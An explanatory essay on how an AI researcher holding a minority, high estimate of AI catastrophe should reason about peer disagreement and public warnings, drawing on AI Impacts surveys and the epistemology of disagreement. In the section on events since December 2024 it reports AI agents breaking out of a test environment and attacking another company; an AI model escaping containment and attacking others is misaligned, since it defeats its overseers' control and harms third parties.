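# Minority expert warnings of AI catastrophe

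## What problem does a researcher in the minority face?

Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers think the technology will probably lead to human extinction, or to an equally severe and lasting loss of human control. Most of their colleagues put the chance far lower. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites estimates ranging from 99%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to effectively zero, from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. A researcher near the top of that range has to decide what to make of her disagreement with people who have considered the same question, have much the same training, and whom she has reason to respect. She also has to decide what to tell a public that cannot easily check her reasoning.

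"Catastrophe" in this debate includes a future in which people survive but permanently lose the power to decide what happens to them. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks them about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces this wording.

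Imagine a researcher called Ruth who has worked in machine learning for fifteen years and publishes at the main conferences. Over several months she closely reads the arguments about advanced AI, including the reassuring ones, and estimates a 60% chance of catastrophe. Then she learns that the median estimate among her colleagues is 10%.

Ruth is invented, but the 10% is real. It comes from the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Her own figure has real counterparts too. When the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk before 2050, three mathematics professors at Chalmers, in Gothenburg, put it between 60% and 80%, as Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google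 DeepMind, puts extinction at about one half and compares it to a coin toss, according to the Czech site SMARTmania, in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. So Ruth has company, though not much: the top quarter of the AI Impacts answers begins at 25%, by the figures that the commentator Richard Hanania gives in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

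### The terms

Ruth's 60% is a credence, a degree of belief stated as a probability. It is not a prediction that the catastrophe will happen, since she gives a 40% chance that it won't. It is also not a frequency, like the share of smokers who develop lung cancer, because there are no past cases to count. As Portfolio points out, such figures are expert judgements about a risk without precedent. In ordinary speech, two people disagree when one accepts a claim and the other rejects it. Philosophers often use the word for any difference in credence, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) calls this use slightly artificial. The broader use suits Ruth's case because neither she nor the median colleague is certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

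The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. Suppose five researchers answer 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%, and Ruth is the one who answers 60%. The median is 10% and the mean is about 19%. If Ruth raises her answer to 95%, the mean rises to about 26% but the median stays at 10%. A few very worried people can therefore pull the mean well above what a typical colleague thinks. In the real survey, the mean was 18.3%. A median of 10% is also compatible with a wide spread of answers on either side, so Ruth should not assume that all her colleagues say 10%.

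How much the 10% should trouble Ruth depends partly on who gave it. An epistemic peer is someone about as likely as she is to be right on the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists evidence, background knowledge, ability, time spent and bias among the things that affect how likely a person is to be right, and a strength in one can offset a weakness in another. A colleague who has read less than Ruth about the risks of advanced AI but knows more about how current systems fail could still be her peer. The entry also distinguishes two senses of "peer". In the first, Ruth thinks, before hearing a colleague's answer, that the two of them are equally likely to judge correctly. In the second, she thinks that if they disagreed, each would be equally likely to be mistaken. If she is very confident of her answer, she can easily regard a colleague as a peer in the first sense and still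 think that he would probably be the one mistaken if they disagreed.

Seeing the 10% gives Ruth evidence about her own reasoning, though no new fact about AI systems. Philosophers call such evidence higher-order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives the stock example of a pilot, Aisha, who calculates from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is flying high enough for lack of oxygen to impair her thinking without her feeling it, and she knows that pilots at that altitude get such calculations right only half the time. Her altitude has no bearing on how much fuel she has, but it would seem reckless to head out over the Pacific as though she had learned nothing. If a well-informed colleague has seen the same evidence and drawn another conclusion, Ruth arguably has a similar reason to wonder whether she has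 made a mistake, as does the colleague on hearing of her 60%. Philosophers disagree about whether such a worry should change her credence, and by how much.

Ruth's credence before that step is her independent impression, which rests on the arguments and evidence alone. Her credence afterward is her all-things-considered view, which also counts other people's opinions as evidence. In a comment on the blog Overcoming Bias, Rolf Nelson complained that there was no accepted name for each person's opinion "before they factored in the opinions of the others", according to the EA Forum's *Independent impression*. The writer Gregory Lewis later made the same distinction between "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered", according to another copy of that entry.

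An independent impression can take into account other people's reasons, but not the mere fact that they hold a view. If a sceptic shows Ruth a gap in her argument and she drops from 60% to 50%, her independent impression has changed. If a hundred sceptics tell her "10%" and nothing else, her impression stays at 60%, and only her all-things-considered view may change. Suppose, for illustration, that her all-things-considered view is 30%.

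### What to believe and what to say

Once Ruth knows of the disagreement, she has to decide what to believe and what, if anything, to say in public. These are separate decisions, but people often treat them as one, assuming that a researcher who defers to her colleagues should keep quiet and one who keeps her own view should speak.

The two decisions also offer different choices, because a person can suspend judgement about what to believe but cannot avoid acting one way or another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor whose colleagues find the case for surgery and the case for medication evenly balanced. The doctor may have no opinion about which is better, but each day she does not operate, she has chosen not to. Ruth is in the same position when a journalist rings. She may have no settled credence, but saying "no comment" will still have effects.

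The decisions also turn on different things. What Ruth should believe depends on evidence, including evidence about how reliable she and her colleagues are. Whether she should speak depends on her credence together with what speaking would do. Let *p* be her credence in catastrophe, *M* the harm that her speaking would prevent, on average, if the danger is real, and *F* the harm that it would do if the danger is not. Then speaking does more good than harm, in expectation, when

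*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If *M* is twenty times *F*, the threshold is 1/21, a little under 5%. Ruth should then speak even if she lowers her estimate from 60% to her colleagues' 10%. But suppose she expects hardly anyone to listen, and thinks a false alarm would make later warnings harder to believe, so that *M* is only half of *F*. The threshold is then two thirds, and she would do better to say nothing even if she keeps her estimate at 60%.

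Both ratios are made up, and nobody knows the true ones. The calculation also leaves out honesty, which requires Ruth's assertions to match her credence even where that credence does not decide whether she should speak. If her all-things-considered credence in catastrophe has fallen to 30%, she cannot sincerely say that catastrophe is, all things considered, more likely than not.

Cases resembling both combinations occur in practice. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said on camera, in a series of interviews about the dangers of superintelligence, that he puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more. The lower end of that estimate is no higher than the survey median, but SMARTmania reports that he considers it an absurdly high number. A researcher can therefore find the risk worth talking about without sharing Ruth's 60% estimate. The evidence for the reverse case, alarm without public speech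 to match, is weaker. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, claimed in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that many executives and senior researchers in the industry choose their words to sound sensible in the press. He added, "I hear the same people express fear privately", according to the text in International Business Times's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. This is one man's report of conversations with people he does not name, so it cannot show how common the gap is. But the behavior he describes is understandable, and a survey of beliefs would not detect it.

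### Three answers to a journalist

If Ruth does take the call and the journalist asks how likely AI is to end in catastrophe, she can reply in three broad ways.

She can defer, which means adopting the field's estimate in place of her own, in belief, in speech or in both. Ruth would say, "The typical estimate in my field is about 10%, and that is the figure I would go by." If she has really moved to 10%, she is reporting what she thinks. If she has deferred only in speech, she is recommending a figure that she believes is six times too low, and she needs a further reason to do that.

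Ruth can present a minority position by stating her view and adding that most of her colleagues don't share it. She might say, "I put the chance at 60%, but most of my colleagues put it much lower, typically at around 10%." With both numbers, the journalist can do some of the weighing. But the journalist can't tell whether 60% is Ruth's independent impression or her estimate after allowing for her colleagues' views, and a wrong guess would mean discounting it twice or not at all.

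Or Ruth can warn with full conviction, giving her own judgement without discounting it for her colleagues' disagreement. She might say, "I think AI is more likely than not to end in human extinction or something as bad, and governments need to act now." Full conviction in this sense doesn't require certainty, so she could also give her 60% estimate.

### Why this is harder than an ordinary scientific dispute

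Scientists often disagree, and usually nobody needs a theory of how the minority should act. If Ruth and a colleague disagreed about whether a new training method works, they could train two models and compare them. While they waited for the results, they could look at how well similar methods had worked before and which of the two researchers had been right more often.

There are no earlier cases of AI catastrophe to look at. International Business Times reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate it" and, in the same interview, that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed not unreasonable. According to Omni, some of the Nordic researchers in the Svenska Dagbladet survey went further and said that far too little is known to make any estimate. Declining to give a number may be right, but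 it does not help Ruth decide what to say on the telephone.

The lack of precedent also makes it hard to tell who is a peer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two students who have compared their mathematics homework answers for years and know that, when they differ, each is right 40% of the time and both are wrong the other 20%. Ruth and her colleagues have no such record on human extinction. They have records on other things, such as predicting what next year's systems will be able to do, but people disagree about how far that skill carries over to predicting extinction.

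They also can't simply wait to see who is right. Experiments on present systems can shift opinion, but the systems that worry Ruth do not exist yet, and the observation that would prove her right is the catastrophe itself. Survival would be only weak evidence for her colleague's view. Ruth's estimate of 60% gives survival a 40% chance, and her colleague's 10% gives it a 90% chance, so survival would favour the colleague by 90 to 40, or a little more than two to one. A single toss that lands heads gives about as much evidence that a coin has two heads rather than being fair. The AI Impacts question also sets no date, so it is not obvious when anyone could declare that humanity had survived.

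Ruth could also do harm either by raising a false alarm or by keeping quiet about a real danger. Field compares AI safety to climate change, where scepticism about the science delayed the policy response. He argues that scepticism about AI safety could be catastrophic, but adds that undue alarm could also do harm and lead to missed opportunities. If Ruth persuades people and is wrong, societies might give up medical and economic gains for nothing, and people may be less willing to listen to the next warning. If she is right but says nothing, there may be no later chance to correct the error. Like scientists in most fields, she can collect more data before deciding whether to raise an alarm, but she has no assurance that evidence strong enough to convince her colleagues would arrive in time to act on it.

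## How sceptical are AI researchers about catastrophe?

The 10% median that troubles Ruth comes from the fourth round of the AI Impacts survey. How much her view differs from her field's depends on whom AI Impacts surveyed and how widely their answers varied around that median. AI researchers also appear much less worried in other surveys.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 and 2022 it invited authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. Publishing at one of these venues is good evidence that someone knows how to do AI research. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which reports on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, acknowledges that it is not evidence of forecasting skill.

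The oldest relevant question is about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assume that such machines will eventually exist and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported a median of 5% for the worst outcome in 2016, and the median was still 5% in 2022 and 2023. The median for the best outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022.

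Since 2022 AI Impacts has also asked about catastrophe directly, assigning each respondent at random to one version of the question. The general version covers extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances of any kind. The loss-of-control version covers only cases where that outcome results from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". A third version, added in 2023, limits the general question to the next hundred years.

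The table shows the main results. The 2022 and 2023 figures come from Grace and colleagues, except the mean of 16.2%, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives for the 1,321 people who answered the general version. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's account of the latest round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

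| Round | Question | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Extremely bad outcome | 5% | – | – |
| 2022 | Extremely bad outcome | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| 2023 | Extremely bad outcome | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment, general version | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| 2024 | Extinction or disempowerment, general version | 10% | 18.3% | – |
| 2024 | Extinction or disempowerment, all three versions pooled (1,489 answers) | – | 18.2% | 51% |

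The median for the general version doubled from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, but opinion probably changed little. In 2023, 47% of respondents gave at least 10% and at least half gave 5% or less, so hardly anyone answered in between. If another 3% of respondents had moved up to 10%, the median would have been 10% that year. Across the three 2023 versions combined, about 47% gave at least 10%, compared with 51% in 2024. The mean rose by only about two percentage points.

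Earlier, between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome had fallen from 14% to 9%, although AI Impacts had widened the pool of invited authors after the first survey. The surveys are good evidence that many AI researchers have taken the risk seriously for years, but much weaker evidence that they are rapidly becoming more alarmed.

### What wording does to the answers

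In 2023 the median answer was 10% for the loss-of-control version of the question and 5% for the general version. These medians are inconsistent as a single forecast, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Each respondent saw only one version, so no individual was inconsistent. Naming a cause may make the outcome easier to imagine. The gap is smaller in the share of respondents who gave at least 10%, which was 51% for the loss-of-control version, 47% for the general version and 41% for the version with a deadline. Still, a change of wording can move that share by ten points, so differences of this size between different organisations' polls don't mean much.

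The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect in a study that AI Impacts discusses in the *FAQ* on its methods. Participants who first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X" gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts replies that a researcher who means a tiny fraction of a percent would enter 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see how they would arrive at 5%. It adds that respondents who have thought a lot about the social impacts of advanced AI give numbers similar to or somewhat higher than those of the rest. This is a fair answer to the charge that people mean a tiny number and enter a bigger one, but a weaker answer to the suspicion that many respondents have no settled probability and base their answers on the form of the question.

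### One number, several meanings

The median of 5% summarises the probabilities respondents gave for extinction, not the share of researchers who expect it. If all 1,321 respondents had answered 5%, the median would have been 5%, but none of them would have expected a catastrophe. The median therefore doesn't show what share of researchers think catastrophe more likely than not.

Another misreading leaves out disempowerment, which the question covers along with extinction. When the 2023 results came out, Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* reported that leading AI scientists saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. It would be the same mistake today to say that the median researcher gives a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". AI Impacts says that it doesn't know how respondents divided their probability between extinction and disempowerment,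 but that some evidence suggests the share for literal extinction is low. Several respondents wrote in that they had other outcomes in mind, and in AI Impacts' experience researchers often say they worry more about things other than extinction.

So the median researcher's probability of everyone dying is probably below 10%, perhaps well below. If Ruth says of her colleagues that "most of them think there's a one-in-ten chance we all die", she will make them sound more alarmed than they are. Her own 60% also includes disempowerment, which a journalist is unlikely to guess unless she explains it.

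The 10% figure is especially confusing because people use it for quite different events. Hinton's 10% was for AI killing everyone within a decade, a far more alarming claim than the survey median. A much milder 10% comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study in which 272 experts answered the same questions more than once and saw a summary of the group's answers in between. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, these experts put the chance of a catastrophe in the next five years at 10% without more safeguards. They defined a catastrophe as anything that caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

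A million deaths would leave more than 99.9% of humanity alive, and the financial test doesn't require any deaths, so a researcher could accept the Delphi figure and still consider extinction almost impossible. Of the 272 participants, 269 had worked on AI risk for at least two years, so the study draws on people who had already decided that the subject deserved their time, rather than on a cross-section of AI researchers. Their 10% therefore neither supports nor undermines the AI Impacts median, and averaging the two figures would make no sense.

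### Who answered and who did not

For the 2024 round, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at the survey's six venues in 2023. Portfolio reports that 2,052 people (about 10%) answered, and that 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

Nine in ten of the people invited didn't answer, and those who did may be more worried about AI than those who didn't. If 51% of the people who answered put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, but only 30% of the people who didn't answer would have, the share among everyone invited would be about 32%. That is about a third of AI researchers rather than half, and no one could detect the error from the answers alone.

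AI Impacts has replied to this worry at length, though with evidence from the 2023 round, when 15% of the people it contacted took part. It told them the survey was about the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk in the invitation. It also offered payment and sent many reminders to give people without strong feelings a reason to take part. Only about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, which limits how many could have left because they disliked what they saw. Human extinction came up no earlier than the third page, and 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end.

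More tellingly, AI Impacts found that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as respondents overall. These people had discussed the subject a few times at most, so a strong interest in AI safety is very unlikely to have drawn them to the survey. Only about 10% of all respondents said the subject particularly interested them, so the share from the AI safety community could not have been much higher.

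Demographic differences in participation skewed the results in more than one direction. Women took part at about two thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia also took part less often than average, but they gave higher probabilities of catastrophe, so their underrepresentation lowered the overall estimate.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows what strong self-selection can look like. It put a slightly altered version of the general question to people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard. Before the event, their mean answer was 50.5% and their median was in the 40% to 60% band. If people like these had made up the AI Impacts sample, its median would have been far above 5%.

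These replies make it unlikely that enthusiasts created the 5% median of 2023, but they give less assurance about the newer figures. In 2024, only 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so a small surplus of worried respondents could explain why the median was 10% rather than 5%. Such a surplus could distort the upper end of the range even more. In the 2024 round, 26% of the pooled answers were 25% or higher. If 10% of the respondents were AI safety enthusiasts, and all of them had answered in that range, removing them would cut the share to about 18%. That is a worst case, and AI Impacts' finding that people who have thought more about the subject give only similar or somewhat higher numbers suggests that the real effect is smaller. Still, the upper end, where Ruth would look for researchers who agree with her, is the least reliable part of the survey.

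AI Impacts thinks that it also reached too few people at the frontier companies, which build the most advanced systems, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which it draws its list. The effect of this gap is harder to guess. Staff at these companies see new systems before anyone else and may have learned something alarming or reassuring. They also have careers and often money invested in the technology. The Delphi study doesn't fill the gap, as only nine of its experts worked at a frontier company.

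### The evidence for scepticism

A researcher who thinks Ruth is far too worried can point to a larger survey. Portfolio describes a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question. This is very probably the 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London, since AI Impacts describes that survey as 53% larger than its own 2023 round, which would make it about 4,250 people. AI Impacts criticises the survey's methods, particularly its 4% response rate. As a rival, AI Impacts has an interest in making that criticism, but a 4% response rate does leave even more room for bias than a 10% one.

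The 3% and the 51% are compatible because the surveys asked different questions. AI Impacts asked for a probability, while the larger study asked people to name their chief worry. A researcher might think that AI-generated falsehoods are already damaging elections and are nearly certain to do more damage, and also see a 10% chance of catastrophe at some unknown date. Asked for his main concern, he may well say "misinformation", which would put him among the 97% in the larger study and the 51% in the AI Impacts survey.

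AI Impacts' respondents show the same pattern. According to Portfolio, 83% of them thought in 2024 that false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. The shares were 46% and 43% for two scenarios about powerful AI systems with badly set goals. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), which compares AI practitioners with the public, also finds inaccurate information among the most pressing concerns. Researchers can thus take the possibility of catastrophe seriously and still rank it below several nearer problems.

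A sceptic could answer that anyone who truly believed in a 10% chance of losing everything would surely name it as their main concern, so respondents must be writing down 10% without believing it. The objection has some force. Half the sample giving at least 10% is also hard to reconcile with a 2022 survey of computational linguists by Michael and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues summarise. Only 36% of those linguists agreed it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 64% disagreed. The linguists are a different population, and only about 5% of those invited took part. Still, a person who gives 10% to human extinction or something comparable should presumably find a nuclear-scale disaster at least plausible.

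But people often worry most about what is near and likely, even when something remote would be far worse. Many of the respondents may never have worked out what a 10% chance of catastrophe would imply for their priorities. Those who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median as everyone else, which counts against the charge that enthusiasts inflated the result. It also means that much of the field's estimate consists of quick guesses.

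Grace and colleagues also report results that suggest more scepticism. In 2023 they asked 671 respondents to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% said to a large extent or almost entirely. Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may have had the general public in mind, so the result doesn't show what respondents think of a worried colleague such as Ruth. They also review a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, which found a median of only 2% for extremely bad outcomes. About 20% of the researchers invited to that survey took part, a higher rate than in either of the last two AI Impacts rounds. But a higher response rate doesn't always come with a lower median. AI Impacts had a somewhat higher response rate in 2016 than in 2023, and the median was 5% both times.

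General optimism about AI is poor evidence of scepticism about catastrophe, because a person can expect things to go well and still think the chance of disaster is much too high. In a 2023 poll of 216 computer science professors, also in the review by Grace and colleagues, 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where AI would end up. But in the 2023 AI Impacts round, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

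### What has happened since December 2024

Respondents to the latest AI Impacts survey answered 21 months before the results were available. They answered before the events of 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another AI company, and when Coxon's resignation from Anthropic led other researchers to voice similar fears, as NDTV reports. These events very likely changed some researchers' estimates. But some may have found it reassuring that the failures were noticed and survivable, so the direction of the change is a guess until someone repeats the question.

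Newer polls don't yet settle the question. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In AI Impacts' 2024 round, only 34% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years. The contrast is suggestive, but the questions differ. A researcher might want the leading companies to slow down while being content with the pace of AI as a whole.

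An October 2026 poll by the news site Cybernews had only 103 respondents. Even if Cybernews had drawn them at random from the whole field, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about ten points. That is more than the change in the AI Impacts figures between 2023 and 2024, and a sample that isn't random can be off by much more. Neither poll is good evidence that Ruth's colleagues have come to share her view.

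### Where the minority begins

Whether a researcher belongs to a minority depends on the threshold used. In the 2024 round, half of the respondents gave at least 10%, so a researcher who says "10%" in public is giving a typical answer. About a quarter gave 25% or more. By the quartiles that Hanania gives, about a quarter also answered 1% or less, so researchers who dismiss the risk as negligible are a minority of roughly the same size.

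Ruth's 60% is less common, though the quartiles don't show exactly how much less. Fewer than 26% of respondents can have given her answer or a higher one, because that 26% also includes everyone who said 25%, 30% or 40%. The mean of 18.3% implies that the top quarter of answers averaged between about 37% and 62%. If the lower three quarters had answered as high as the quartiles allow, at 1%, 10% and 25% respectively, they would contribute (1 + 10 + 25) / 4 = 9 points to the mean, and the top quarter would have to average about 37% to supply the other 9.3. If the lower three quarters had answered as low as possible, at 0%, 1% and 10%, the top quarter would have to average about 62%.

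The most worried quarter of the sample gave an average answer between 37% and 62%. Ruth is near or above the middle of that group, so she is unusual but not an extreme outlier. The figures are consistent with anywhere from almost nobody to nearly a quarter of the sample answering above 50%, and saying more precisely how rare her view is would require the individual answers.

The three Chalmers professors who gave between 60% and 80% made up 6% of the 50 people in Svenska Dagbladet's survey of November 2026. Their figures cover only the years to 2050, so their estimates without a deadline could only be the same or higher. However, the newspaper didn't draw its experts at random, and three mathematicians at one university may well have influenced one another. The survey shows that some established academics make such estimates, but the 6% shouldn't be applied to the whole field.

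The surveys show no sceptical consensus, if that means nearly all AI researchers consider catastrophe too unlikely to bother with. Hanania goes a little too far in concluding that the field can't agree on anything, because 74% of the pooled answers in 2024 were below 25%, and so less than half of Ruth's figure. Most of her colleagues think the danger is smaller than she does, but many of them would still call it serious.

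They are also divided over what to do, in ways that their probability estimates don't fully explain. According to Portfolio, 72% of respondents in 2024 wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, up from 49% in 2016. They split almost evenly on the pace of development, with 34% most optimistic about faster progress, 34% about slower progress and 29% about the current speed. If Ruth calls for more safety research, most of her field agrees with her, whatever she thinks the probability is, but a call for a slowdown would have had the support of about a third of the field at the end of 2024.

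## What should disagreement among equals do to a belief?

Suppose Ruth accepts that the colleagues who put the risk far below her 60% are, on the whole, as likely to be right as she is. Whether she should accept this is a separate question. Philosophers usually begin with cases where two people are clearly equals, and the best known is set in a restaurant.

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, describes five friends who add a 20% tip to their bill and split it evenly. One works out in her head that each person owes $43, and another gets $45. The two have done this many times, and when they have disagreed, each has been right equally often. Neither is tired, has drunk more than the other or feels less sure than usual. Christensen thinks both should lose confidence in their own answers until $43 and $45 seem about equally likely.

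Figures from Justin's *More Hope for Conciliationism* (2025) show why. They describe two copy-editors who count the mistakes in the same texts, but they apply equally well to the diners. Out of a hundred bills, the two diners agree and are right on 80, agree and are wrong on 10, and disagree on the other 10, with each of them right on five of those. Before the first diner hears her friend's answer, she should be 85% confident in her own, since she is right on 85 of the bills. When her friend says "$45", she learns that this is one of the ten bills on which they disagree, and on those she is right only half the time. She hasn't found an error in her sum, and there may not be one, but she now has less reason to rely on it.

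The same reasoning applies where judgement matters more than arithmetic. In another of Christensen's cases, two weather forecasters with the same training, data and track record put the chance of rain at 55% and 45%. The first might say that the data support 55%, so her colleague must have made a mistake. Christensen's reply is that if someone had asked her the day before who would more probably be at fault in such a disagreement, she would have said that they were equally likely to be. She also knew then that she would have a convincing argument for her own figure, so having one now is no reason to change her mind about who made the mistake.

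### Equal weight and independence

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, generalizes this into the equal weight view. When you learn that someone disagrees with you, your probability that you are right should equal the probability you would have given beforehand to being right if such a disagreement arose. "Beforehand" means leaving aside your own reasoning about the disputed question, even if you did it years before you met the other person. For the diners, the answer is 50%, but it might be 80% if you know that your friend thinks badly in hot weather and the evening is hot. The equal weight view is the strictest well-known form of conciliationism, the family of theories on which you should move towards a peer's view when you learn that the peer disagrees. On steadfast views, you may sometimes keep your original belief.

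Elga's main argument is that favouring your own verdicts over an equal's would let you conclude, without evidence, that you are the better judge. Suppose you and a friend judge a hundred horse races by eye and disagree about every one. You start out thinking that she is as good a judge as you are, and you never learn which horses won. If you were entitled to be 70% confident of your own verdict each time, you would expect to have been right about 70 of the races and your friend about 30, and you would conclude that you were a much better judge. But you have only compared your answers with hers, which can't show that yours are better.

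To prevent this, conciliationists rely on the independence principle, under which anyone judging a dissenter's reliability should set aside the disputed reasoning. Without it, the first diner could argue, "The answer is $43, my friend says $45, so my friend has made a mistake." Christensen points out that she could use the same argument against 17 brilliant calculators who had all reached $45, and that this would be grossly irrational even if $43 were correct. Ruth would make the same mistake if she reasoned that the risk is 60%, her colleagues say 10%, and so they have misjudged it. Each of them could use the same reasoning to dismiss her.

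The principle still allows people to discount a dissenter on other grounds. If a friend insists that her child is the best violinist in the school, you can doubt her because parents tend to overrate their children, without first judging how well the child plays.

Ruth disagrees with a large part of a field, which makes her position harder than the diner's. Elga accepts that if 99 people you count as peers have each considered a question independently, your own careful thought should get only about a hundredth of the total weight. He admits that this is a little odd, since you might as well form opinions by polling people. Ruth already has a poll of her colleagues, but they read the same papers and talk to one another, so a hundred of them don't amount to a hundred independent judgements. Their answers are also far from unanimous.

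### Kelly's reply

Thomas Kelly, the best-known critic of the equal weight view, thinks it leaves out what the evidence supports, which matters most. In 2005 he argued that the rational response to a disagreement depends on who actually judged the evidence correctly. If the diner who got $43 added correctly, she may keep her answer, and her friend should change theirs.

Kelly supported this with Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory about whether to take one box or two. He compared two worlds with exactly the same arguments about the puzzle. In one, opinion is evenly split. In the other, everyone happens to find the case for one box convincing. Kelly argued that a student should be equally confident in both worlds, because the arguments are the same and how many people accept them is an accident. Ruth might similarly say that most people in her field could easily have ended up alarmed,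 so it shouldn't matter to her that they aren't. Christensen answers that we always knew somebody *could* disagree, so we learn nothing new from that possibility, but when a peer actually disagrees, it is more probable that we have made a mistake.

Kelly later defended a milder theory, the total evidence view. *Conciliation without Command* (Chaturvedi and Kashyap, 2026) summarises it as the view that a rational person weighs both the original evidence and the higher-order evidence that comes from the disagreement. Suppose Ruth has a colleague, Daniel, who has worked in the field for as long as she has, has read the same papers and puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, but the papers, properly weighed, support something near 60%. Under the equal weight view, Ruth should move towards Daniel's estimate just as he should move towards hers, even though she read the papers correctly. On Kelly's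 view, their two opinions may roughly cancel out, but the papers still favour a high estimate, so Ruth should lower hers a little and Daniel should raise his a lot. If the papers really support 1%, Ruth should change her estimate more than Daniel changes his.

As Christensen argues, neither of them can tell by introspection or hard thinking which case they are in. Like Aisha, the pilot who may be short of oxygen, each could have reasoned badly without noticing. If both follow the rule that the better reasoner may revise their belief less, both will probably do so, since each thinks their own reasoning is better.

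Kelly can fairly answer that people can also break the rule "Believe what your evidence supports" without noticing, and few would give it up for that reason. A theory can correctly describe what makes a belief reasonable without giving anyone a test to apply. Christensen himself accepts that a forecaster who misreads the data and ignores her colleague makes two mistakes, while the colleague who reads the data correctly and ignores her makes only one. But Ruth needs advice she can follow before she knows who is right, and the objection succeeds on that point.

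A second difficulty arises in the restaurant case, where the total on the bill and the rules for splitting it logically guarantee the correct share. If that guarantee still counts as evidence, it is hard to see how a friend's opinion could ever outweigh it. Yet Kelly agrees that people should sometimes move toward the other person's view in such cases. Chaturvedi and Kashyap therefore side with Christensen, who argues that Kelly's theory also needs something like the independence principle. This difficulty is less serious for Ruth's question, because nothing she has read guarantees any particular probability of catastrophe. Kelly's theory is more plausible there than in the restaurant, but also harder to apply.

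### An answer larger than the whole bill

Christensen then changes the restaurant story so that the friend says each person owes $450, more than the whole bill. The first diner can keep her belief that each share is $43 almost unchanged, even though her friend's record is as good as before.

Her certainty that $450 is wrong isn't enough to justify dismissing it, as Christensen shows with a lottery example. Your friend holds one of a million tickets, and to find its entry number you have to add up three long numbers printed on it. You add them, compare the total with the winning number in the newspaper and find that the ticket has lost, as you were already nearly certain it would. Your friend then adds them and says that it has won. If you can rule out a joke, you should be much less confident that it lost, because one of you has added wrongly and it could as easily have been you.

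The diner can blame her friend for the mistake without assuming that $43 is correct, because she has used a more reliable method. She can see that one share can't exceed the total, and people get this check wrong far less often than mental arithmetic. She also has no reason to think that her friend made the check, since anyone who did would have rejected $450 at once.

Elga discusses a similar pair of answers, $28 and $280, and then makes the case symmetrical. In this version, your friend finds $28 as ridiculous as you find $280, and the two of you have often clashed like this, with each having to admit being wrong about half the time. You should then think she is as likely to be right as you are, however absurd her answer seems.

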